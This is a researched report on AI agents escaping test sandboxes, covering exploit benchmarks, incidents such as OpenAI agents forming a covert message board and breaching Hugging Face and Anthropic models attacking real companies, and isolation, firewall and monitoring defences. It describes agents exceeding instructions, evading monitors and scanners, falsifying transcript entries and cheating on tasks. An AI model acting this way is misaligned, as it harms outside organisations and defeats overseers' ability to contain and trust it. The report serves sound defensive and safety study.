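Anthropic found evidence in April 2026 that newer virtualization software has exploitable errors too. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language, the class that includes Rust. Such languages still let programmers switch off the memory checks in marked sections of code, and a virtual machine monitor needs some of these sections because it works directly with the hardware's memory.

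The error let a malicious guest write to a host process's memory outside the permitted area. An attacker could easily have used it to crash software on the host, and might have combined it with other flaws to escape. Mythos Preview tried to build a working exploit but failed.

The failure is notable because Mythos Preview was already good at building exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 known flaws, since fixed, in open-source programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel. The model received the vulnerable code and a description of each flaw, and had two hours to exploit it with some common protections turned off. It succeeded with the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, and broke in through a different flaw in another 69. It was also one of only two models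 to produce kernel exploits frequently. The virtual machine monitor may have been better protected than these targets, or the error in it may have been of little use to an attacker.

Anthropic withheld the product's name because the flaw had no patch, and the name was still missing from its post in July 2026. Firecracker is a plausible candidate. MITRE's *Out-of-bounds Write in Firecracker virtio-pci Transport* (2026), published the same day as Anthropic's post, describes the same general type of error. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5747*, a copy of that record in another catalogue, credits Anthropic with the discovery. Firecracker is also written in Rust. However, the record lists patched versions, while Anthropic called its flaw unpatched. A patch could have come out just after Anthropic finished writing, or these could be two different flaws.

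### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and classed it as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host, using flaws it had discovered. It also found a way for an ordinary user to become root on a hardened operating system. Operators don't usually contain agents with a browser sandbox, but container escapes often involve becoming root.

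The security company Irregular, which tested the model in cooperation with OpenAI, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its FrontierCyber challenges use current software and devices with no planted flaws. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard but none at the top level, "Elite". Irregular found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. OpenAI also described its target browser and operating system as hardened, so the two companies' targets probably differed in difficulty.

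A possible problem with tests that use old flaws, including SandboxEscapeBench, is that models remember the flaws from training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser engine, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different one it remembered. But memory explains only part of its ability, because Astra also did well on flaws from after its training data ended and found two zero-days in the process. AISI keeps a private set of tasks to limit the effect of memory on its own escape tests.

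### Ability and inclination

The agents in the escape tests were instructed to try to escape. SandboxEscapeBench prompts the model to help a well-intentioned security company and allows it to do anything necessary to complete the challenge. Dinaburg presented the escape as a hacking contest. These results show what an agent can do when someone wants it to escape, or what it might do if it adopted that goal for another reason. They provide little evidence of how often an agent would try to escape while doing ordinary work.

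SandboxEscapeBench had no monitoring, intrusion detection or defenders, so the agents didn't need to avoid being noticed. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating its success rates as the chance of an escape from a defended system. They also note that their agents were fairly simple, and that web search or persistent memory might raise the success rates.

Monitoring would make an escape harder, but it can also fail. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the company's internal monitors, the model sometimes succeeded while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read.

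Whether an agent is willing to do something dangerous needs to be tested separately. RedCode, for example, checks whether agents will run or write risky code. Across 19 models, agents were more willing to reject risky operating-system actions than code with subtle bugs, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field.

After its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, OpenAI built a test that bears more directly on escape. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model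 is reliable, and that Astra may sometimes recognise when it is being tested. If Astra behaved well only because it recognised this test, its result would have been the same.

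## Incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

Since 2024, AI agents have broken through the limits of several tests that were not about escaping. Most of these agents were doing hacking exercises and attacked something other than the intended target. AI companies disclosed most of the incidents themselves, so the public record probably omits some. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions in other ways, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

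### Three early cases

The earliest well-known case is a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1. The model was supposed to attack a program in another container, but that container had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured Docker interface that should have been out of its reach, and used it to start a new copy of the container and read the hidden text it had been looking for. This harmed nobody outside the test, and OpenAI described the behaviour in the model's documentation.

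In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached the internet from a restricted environment during a safety test in which a researcher had told it to try to escape. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's safety report for the model, describes a "moderately sophisticated" exploit that gave the model access to systems it was not supposed to reach. The researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. The model also went beyond its instructions by publishing details of its actions online.

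The third case involved an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how staff set it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox was supposed to block external access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one found a flaw in the sandbox after an hour and submitted its work.

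The harm was minor and OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the new training method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

On another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the test's servers. When a security scanner blocked its login token, it disguised the token and openly wrote to the user that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of incidents like these and restored it after adding a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single actions.

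### Warning signs at OpenAI

The most serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which models have to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

Each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Many containers had no internet connection. For installing software, OpenAI ran an internal copy of JFrog's package service, Artifactory. The agents could reach this service, which had internet access and fetched public software for them. Many agents shared a single login for it.

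The events leading to the attack began two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent received a spreadsheet task on 8 May that depended on files it could not download. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the package service fetch the files. This failed but left a file on the service. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and the next day other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared login let them do this without exploiting a flaw.

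The notes grew into a message board. The board fits Lampson's idea of a covert channel, because agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were using a software installation service to pass messages. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

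On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool detected one or more of them scanning the internal network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop.

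It continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use of the service made it crash late on 4 July. Investigators discovered only after the crash that agents had taken over the service. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login from new work, reported the flaw to JFrog and started a fresh copy, which erased the messages. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance at that point. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and the responders had identified it on 27 June. The company had the information it needed to keep the tests closed, but either that information had not reached the people making the decision or they had not understood it.

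### How the agents got online

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt service, using a different flaw from before that was unknown at the time. JFrog has since fixed several flaws in the service. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about such incidents, counted eight that JFrog credits to OpenAI in the release notes.

A new message board appeared the same day. One agent had worked for hours on a task before concluding that it was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could not produce the required result. It left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

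On 9 July an agent gained root access to the virtual machine running its container, and a second agent did the same that night. Both were container escapes, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that either agent got out of the virtual machine. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. It got online through the package service instead, as other agents had done the day before without leaving their containers.

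The August report corrects OpenAI's first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026), which described models moving through the company's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. According to the August report, the package service made requests to the internet on the agents' behalf.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Once online, the agents looked for material about their test. On 9 July they found a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, without password protection, for CyberGym, a related hacking test. Agents gained root access inside the customer's container and used it as a base for reaching other sites. Modal says that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". OpenAI's report supports this, since it describes the agents controlling one customer's container but not escaping it.

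On 10 July an agent found login tokens for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files, including passwords for its internal systems. By that afternoon they could run commands on the server. Less than 13 hours after taking control of one server process, they had administrator-level access across several of the company's Kubernetes clusters.

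The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and gained root access to at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data, and collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, remote-access network and messaging system. On 13 July they altered a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but it never reached Hugging Face's products.

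Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. When the disclosure came out on 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The agents also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says they used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data from the other two.

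### Who noticed

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the break-in. The company then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial AI models refused to help because the log was full of attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an openly available Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The company could tell that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was.

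OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still active inside the company's network, where they had regained administrator control of the package service on 13 July. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container that ran the service and gain root access to the host machine. In a separate run that day, agents based on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to take control of a Kubernetes cluster and reach some of OpenAI's cloud passwords. These agents also opened connections that may have exposed a few internal systems to the internet.

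On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package service's credentials. According to OpenAI, this later activity in its own network triggered the alert. OpenAI's monitoring had not caught the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators connected the activity to that attack on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

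In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas that the models had used for messages. By then, agents had been online for almost two weeks, and more than three weeks had passed since the alert of 27 June. OpenAI later rebuilt the affected systems and redesigned its sandboxes.

### What the independent review found

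OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on their review of about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

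The review agrees with OpenAI that impossible tasks caused much of the behaviour. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget could spend days looking for ways to cheat.

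OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent received a high score after exploiting a flaw to copy a program it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised data sharing between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. The attack therefore looks more like the result of habits that training had reinforced than a sudden change in behaviour.

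The review by Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had first reported, in its July disclosure, that they were after the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret text that counts as proof of success. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the text. They hoped that records on Hugging Face would help them fool this check.

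OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The agents could have submitted the text and received full marks, so the attack gave them no advantage, even as a way to cheat. OpenAI accepted this in August.

The two accounts differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had made one command appear in place of another or altered a command's output. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate log, but the reviewers worked from transcripts that OpenAI gave them. All the falsified entries they noticed were small tests. Larger or subtler changes would have been harder to find, so an operator can't assume that the transcript of a capable agent is a complete record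 of what it did.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that attacking an outside company with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized", but added that it might help with the goal. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack took part. The agents treated each other's requests much like instructions from a user. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate might explain this.

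OpenAI first reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack. According to the review, however, many agents, including those coordinating the others, stopped running at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity had therefore fallen sharply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. If the coordinating agents had kept running, the damage might have been worse.

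The reviewers spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models under investigation and made errors that they did not catch for some time. Their review did not cover the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. It supports OpenAI's statement that agents got out of their containers, because one method of falsifying records required them to do so. OpenAI is the main source for most other details about which barriers failed.

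### Tests that were online by mistake

The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, each involving a different model and a different organisation. All three happened in test environments supplied by Irregular, the security company that later tested GPT-6 Astra.

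The test environments were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. They were supposed to be offline, and the prompts told the models so. The models had instructions to break into a fictional target, with no limits on where to look, and could reach real systems without defeating any barrier.

In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious harm of the three incidents. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

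In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real computers had already run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package's code stole credentials from that computer, and the model used them to get further into the security company's systems. Early on, the model had written that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then talked itself out of this objection, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

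In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It later noticed that the application had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the application was real, and stopped.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusions. Anthropic had also missed them, the earliest since April, until it began a review on 23 July that identified all three within a day. Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring, or checking every internet route before the tests, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

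Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic says a large scan of its transcripts flagged only these four incidents as serious. It traces all four to the same supplier and a misconfigured internet connection, and has agreed to let METR investigate.

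OpenAI had a similar incident at Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes an August post in which OpenAI says a misconfigured test was connected to the internet and its fictional target had the same name as a real domain. The model mistook the real website for part of the test and exploited it. The description closely matches Anthropic's first incident, so the two companies may have been using the same exercise.

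Anthropic considers its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That fairly describes how the models got online and much of what they did next, since they had false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the company was real. OpenAI's agents had less excuse, because many of them knew they were attacking an outside company and had instructions to use only the intended flaw.

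On 4 August AISI reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a hacking test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure of containment. Network isolation isn't possible when a test requires a connection, so the testers depended on the model to stay within its instructions.

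### Which boundaries failed

| Incident | Intended boundary | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | No control over the test's host | Misconfigured container-management interface |
| Claude Mythos Preview, reported April 2026 | Restricted network access | The model found an exploit, after a researcher told it to try |
| OpenAI model that posted to GitHub, reported July 2026 | No external access | Flaw in the sandbox |
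| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: getting online | No direct internet access | Flaws in a shared software-package service |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: inside OpenAI | Containers | Agents gained root on the virtual machine around their container, and later on a machine under the package service |
| Four Anthropic incidents, January to July 2026 | No internet access | Misconfiguration left the tests online |
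| OpenAI model tested by Irregular, reported August 2026 | No internet access | Misconfiguration left the test online |
| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI, reported August 2026 | Instructions only | The model took unauthorised actions |

In the recorded incidents, agents usually got out through misconfiguration or shared services. Of the nine in which a technical boundary failed, six resulted from misconfiguration, and a seventh, the most damaging, began with the package service. In the other two, agents got past restrictions on external access. OpenAI has not said which part of the sandbox was at fault in the GitHub case. No published account of the nine incidents describes an escape through a hypervisor.

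Five of the six cases happened in environments from one supplier, so the count makes misconfiguration look more widespread than the evidence supports. Companies that use other suppliers, or build their own tests, may have different weaknesses.

Containers failed in the Hugging Face incident. Agents did not need the escapes of 9 July to get online, but the escape on 19 July let them move through OpenAI's network. Fixing only the package service would have left the containers open to escape.

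The lack of hypervisor escapes in these incidents is weak evidence of how strong hypervisors are, because the agents had easier ways out. OpenAI's agents could get online by sending requests to a service they already had permission to use, whereas Dinaburg's agent had to work much harder to escape an up-to-date virtual machine. If operators close the easier routes, an agent that keeps trying for days will have more reason to attack the hypervisor.

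## Which software defences have held

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI required all its research containers to run inside microVMs. Vercel (2026), a cloud company whose Sandbox product runs code for AI agents, already considered microVMs the standard way to run untrusted code. The public record mostly supports that preference, but a microVM covers only part of what an agent can attack. The worst reported flaw in Vercel's service was in the host's kernel, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service that microVMs would have left just as exposed.

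### Smaller targets

Amazon built Firecracker to run its cloud customers' programs and released it as open-source software in 2018. It does QEMU's job in about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, according to Amazon's engineers in 2020. Much of the difference comes from devices that Firecracker leaves out. Its guests get a disk, a network card, a serial console and little else. They have no display, USB controller, floppy drive or shared folders, so many of the best-known escapes from VMware and QEMU would have nothing to attack.

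Firecracker runs as an ordinary process on the host, and a companion program called the jailer starts it with few permissions. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as "a second line of defense" in case someone breaks out of the microVM. The bulletin announced a flaw in the jailer, which mishandled links between files and could overwrite files on the host. An attacker needed access to the host to exploit the flaw, so a guest could not use it to escape. The flaw resembles those in runc, because both programs have high privileges while they handle files that someone else may have prepared.

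In April 2026, Amazon disclosed an out-of-bounds write that a guest could reach in Firecracker's code for connecting virtual devices. According to GCVE, an attacker with root access in the guest could crash Firecracker and might be able to run code on the host. Running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, so operators who choose the kernel themselves were at less risk. New features can add code for guests to attack, and this flaw first appeared in version 1.13.0, years after Firecracker's release.

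Google's gVisor, also released in 2018, protects the host's kernel without simulating a whole machine. A program written in Go acts as the sandbox's kernel. It receives the system calls that a container would normally send to the host, carries out most of them itself and relies on the host's kernel for only a limited set of operations. An agent in the sandbox therefore usually can't reach flaws in rarely used parts of Linux. However, programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some that need unusual kernel features don't run at all. gVisor has had flaws too, including a gap in its filter in 2018 that would have let an attacker who had taken over the gVisor process rename files on the host.

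Both products have short lists of published flaws, and nobody is known to have escaped to a host through Firecracker's own code. Dinaburg's agent escaped an ordinary virtual machine, but when it attacked Firecracker it only managed to freeze the host. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against each other on the same benchmark. An operator trying to choose the stronger product therefore has to rely mostly on arguments about their design.

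### A million-dollar test

The main public test of a hardened microVM service ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026. Vercel invited outside researchers to break out of its Sandbox and offered up to $50,000 per report and $1 million in total. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM on a physical server in Amazon's cloud, and the customer's code runs in a container inside the microVM. Vercel does not count the container as a security boundary. It assumes that hostile code already has root there and controls the guest's kernel, so an escape from the container that stayed inside the microVM was outside the contest.

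Vercel offered rewards to researchers who could break out of the microVM to reach the host or another customer's sandbox, or get past the firewall to send data to a destination the customer had not approved. Rewards started at $1,000, and the highest was for a flaw that let someone read or change another customer's data. Vercel paid only for attacks demonstrated on a working sandbox, so the results are more informative than a count of suspicious-looking pieces of code.

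Shortly before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer used an openly available model without safeguards to attack the service. The model did not escape, but it mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine for testing ideas and wrote a program to search for bugs.

Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the contest's only critical flaw, PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), after three days of work. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which did not properly check some of the information attached to packets from a guest. Wallen reports in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* that Yibelo received $50,000, the most that Vercel offered for one report.

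In its findings report, summarised in The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Vercel confirmed that the flaw leaked memory from its live servers. Each packet could leak about 32 bytes of host memory, enough for an encryption key, and the guest could keep sending packets. Yibelo also crashed a host and gained root access to it, but only on test machines set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said no report in the contest showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. By mid-October there was no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

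Firecracker's small size could not prevent this escape, because the host has to carry its guests' network traffic whichever emulator it runs. Yibelo found no misconfiguration in Vercel's service, considered it better hardened than is normal for the industry, and reproduced the escape in many other hypervisor environments. Vercel notified other affected providers. Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the fix, which added a check at five places in the kernel. It was deliberately partial, and he called it "a defence in depth measure".

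The contest was a good result for Firecracker and KVM, since two weeks of paid attacks produced no critical flaw in either. The evidence is limited, though, because the rewards were relatively low. Ars Technica reported that Google had paid $250,000 for Januscape in July, five times Vercel's maximum, so anyone who already had a new escape through KVM had a strong reason to take it to Google.

Yibelo told The Hacker News that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning in pwn.ai's research system, while people directed the investigation and checked the interesting results on machines they controlled.

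### Memory-safe languages and proofs

Amazon wrote Firecracker in Rust, which stops a program from reading or writing outside its own data. Rust does this by rejecting some faulty code before it runs and checking for other faults while it runs. Go offers similar protection. Buffer overflows and the use of freed memory caused many of the escapes from older emulators, so removing them is a large gain.

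Rust offers no such protection in code where programmers have switched off its checks. Firecracker's out-of-bounds write must have involved such code, as did the error that Claude Mythos Preview found in an unnamed virtual machine monitor. Rust also can't detect logic errors. The jailer is written in Rust, but the language allows a program to overwrite the wrong file. The host kernel beneath Firecracker is almost entirely C, including KVM and the networking code behind PwnEscape.

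Formal verification can also rule out mistakes of logic. It is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program does exactly what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a very small kernel that can also run virtual machines. Its developers in Australia finished the main proof in 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work on fewer than 10,000 lines of C. If the proof's assumptions are true, the verified code has no buffer overflows, uses of released memory or other departures from its specification. Later proofs, for certain processors, covered the separation between programs and the translation from C to machine code.

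seL4 has also done well under attack. In trials for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in the mid-2010s, professional hackers started with control of one virtual machine on an unmanned helicopter's computer. They could not break out of it to reach the systems that flew the aircraft.

The main seL4 proof, however, assumes that the hardware behaves as documented and does not cover timing, so it gives no protection against attacks such as Spectre. It also covers only the kernel. A virtual machine on seL4 still needs drivers and emulated devices, most of which are unverified, although the kernel can confine each one to limit the harm from a flaw. A verified kernel also would not have blocked the requests that OpenAI's agents sent to the package service, because the agents had permission to use it.

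Verification on this scale is also impractical for Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code and changes daily. Agents need ordinary Linux software and often graphics processors, so an operator who wanted seL4 underneath would have to run Linux in a virtual machine on top of it and write or adapt much of the supporting software. That may be worthwhile for a small, fixed system such as a gateway between two networks, but it is much less attractive for thousands of general-purpose sandboxes.

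### Network limits outside the virtual machine

An agent with root access can turn off a firewall inside its own virtual machine. Vercel therefore enforces its network rules on the host, where the agent can't change them. The host firewall checks each outgoing connection against the customer's list of approved sites and addresses. It can also add a password or key to a request after the request leaves the microVM, so the agent can use a service without holding the credential. The agent then can't copy the credential or pass it on to other agents, though it can still misuse the service.

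Vercel's firewall also failed. According to Smalley, the flaw that AIR announced in October concerned digital certificates, which are supposed to prove a server's identity. AIR showed that a specially made certificate could help an agent send data to a server outside the approved list. Besides PwnEscape, Yibelo's team had reported a separate way past the network limits. Either flaw could let data out even if the microVM worked perfectly.

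Rules that block particular commands have a much worse record than rules that block destinations. ShellSieve, a project described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, had a language model suggest ways round each list, and tried the suggestions in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A list of forbidden commands has to anticipate every way of achieving the same effect, while a firewall with a list of approved destinations can refuse everything else.

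OpenAI's agents had bypassed its network limits through the package service. On 20 July, OpenAI initially denied its research containers all outbound access. It blocked their access to the package service and later removed the service from that environment.

In its longer-term redesign, OpenAI prohibits high-risk or untrusted workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. The exception is a controlled service that supplies cached web content for particular tasks. OpenAI applies one set of network rules at the sandbox and another across the surrounding cluster of machines. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach.

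These changes would have closed the route the agents used in July. They have a much shorter record than Firecracker or seL4, and the services that remain could still contain unknown flaws. An agent that only needs to edit files and run tests could do without such services if its operator installed the software it needs beforehand.

### Patches and disposable sandboxes

Fast patching works well against public flaws, as long as a patch exists and somebody recognises that it matters. Dinaburg's agent exploited cases where there was no patch and cases where nobody had recognised that the patch mattered. PwnEscape was also unknown when Yibelo used it on Vercel's servers, so fast patching could not have stopped it.

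OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a run in which an automated system confirmed 948 flaws that let someone with limited access to a Linux system gain higher privileges, and generated a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. Not all of these flaws would let an agent out of a container, since some may be in parts of the kernel that containers can't reach. Even so, the number of flaws makes it hard to treat the Linux kernel as a dependable barrier between an agent and the rest of the machine.

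Defenders gain from this kind of search if they can install the fixes before attackers find the same flaws. Criminal groups and small governments can also afford it, and they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to get hundreds of patches reviewed, packaged and installed. Cheap discovery may therefore make shared kernels more dangerous for a while, even if it eventually leaves Linux with fewer flaws.

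Operators can also delete each sandbox after a task and start the next one from a clean copy. This removes any back door an agent has left inside and cuts off slow attacks such as the 15-hour *Rain*, but anything the agent has stored elsewhere remains. OpenAI already gave each run its own container, but agents left messages, keys and attack code on the package service, where later agents found and used them. To get the full benefit, an operator would have to reset everything a sandbox can write to and replace any passwords or keys it could have read.

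### Monitoring that can stop a run

Monitoring can limit the damage after a barrier fails if somebody acts on the alarm. On 27 June OpenAI's responders received an accurate alert and traced it to the right test, but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building tools to halt every run of a particular test or type of agent at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

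The alerts come partly from a system that examines models' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag, and pages them at any hour for the most severe cases. OpenAI says the system would have caught the early activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly, but it is a judgement about an attack that OpenAI had already studied in detail. An unfamiliar attack would be harder to recognise. Agents got online on 8 July and breached Hugging Face on 11 July, so an alarm a little over a day before the breach could have prevented it, but would have come too late to keep the agents contained.

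OpenAI's products also have a feature called auto-review, which was not active in the July tests. A second model examines commands that need extra permissions before they run, and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. OpenAI tried auto-review on records of the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Checking a command in advance can prevent harm that an alarm would only report, though the reviewing model can make mistakes.

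A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning will miss more if the model writes less about what it is doing, as GPT-6 Astra does. OpenAI is also adding sensors on the host machines and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Babcock and colleagues recommended such tripwires in 2017. They work even if the agent's reasoning reveals nothing, but an agent that takes over the host may be able to switch off the sensors there.

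### When two barriers share a part

Operators combine these defences so that one failure does not let an agent out. If an agent has to get past two barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same attempt is one in 10,000.

That multiplication is valid only if the second barrier is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. In general, the probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has. If both barriers depend on the same component, one flaw in it can defeat them together, and the second probability may be far higher than one in 100.

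In the table below, each barrier on its own still fails once in 100 attempts. The rows differ in how many of those failures come from a shared component and so defeat both barriers.

| Share of each barrier's failures that come from the shared component | Chance that both barriers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in ten | About 1 in 925 |
| Half | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

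Even if only a tenth of the failures come from the shared component, a double failure is about 11 times as likely as you would calculate by multiplying the two barriers' failure probabilities. If all of them do, the second barrier adds no protection.

A container and an ordinary user account both restrict an agent, but the same kernel enforces both restrictions, so Copy Fail could defeat them together. Srnka (2026), head of engineering at E2B, a company that sells sandboxes for agents, wrote in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why* that the flaw did not affect E2B. Srnka has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound if every sandbox has its own kernel, because an agent that exploited the flaw would then control only its own virtual machine.

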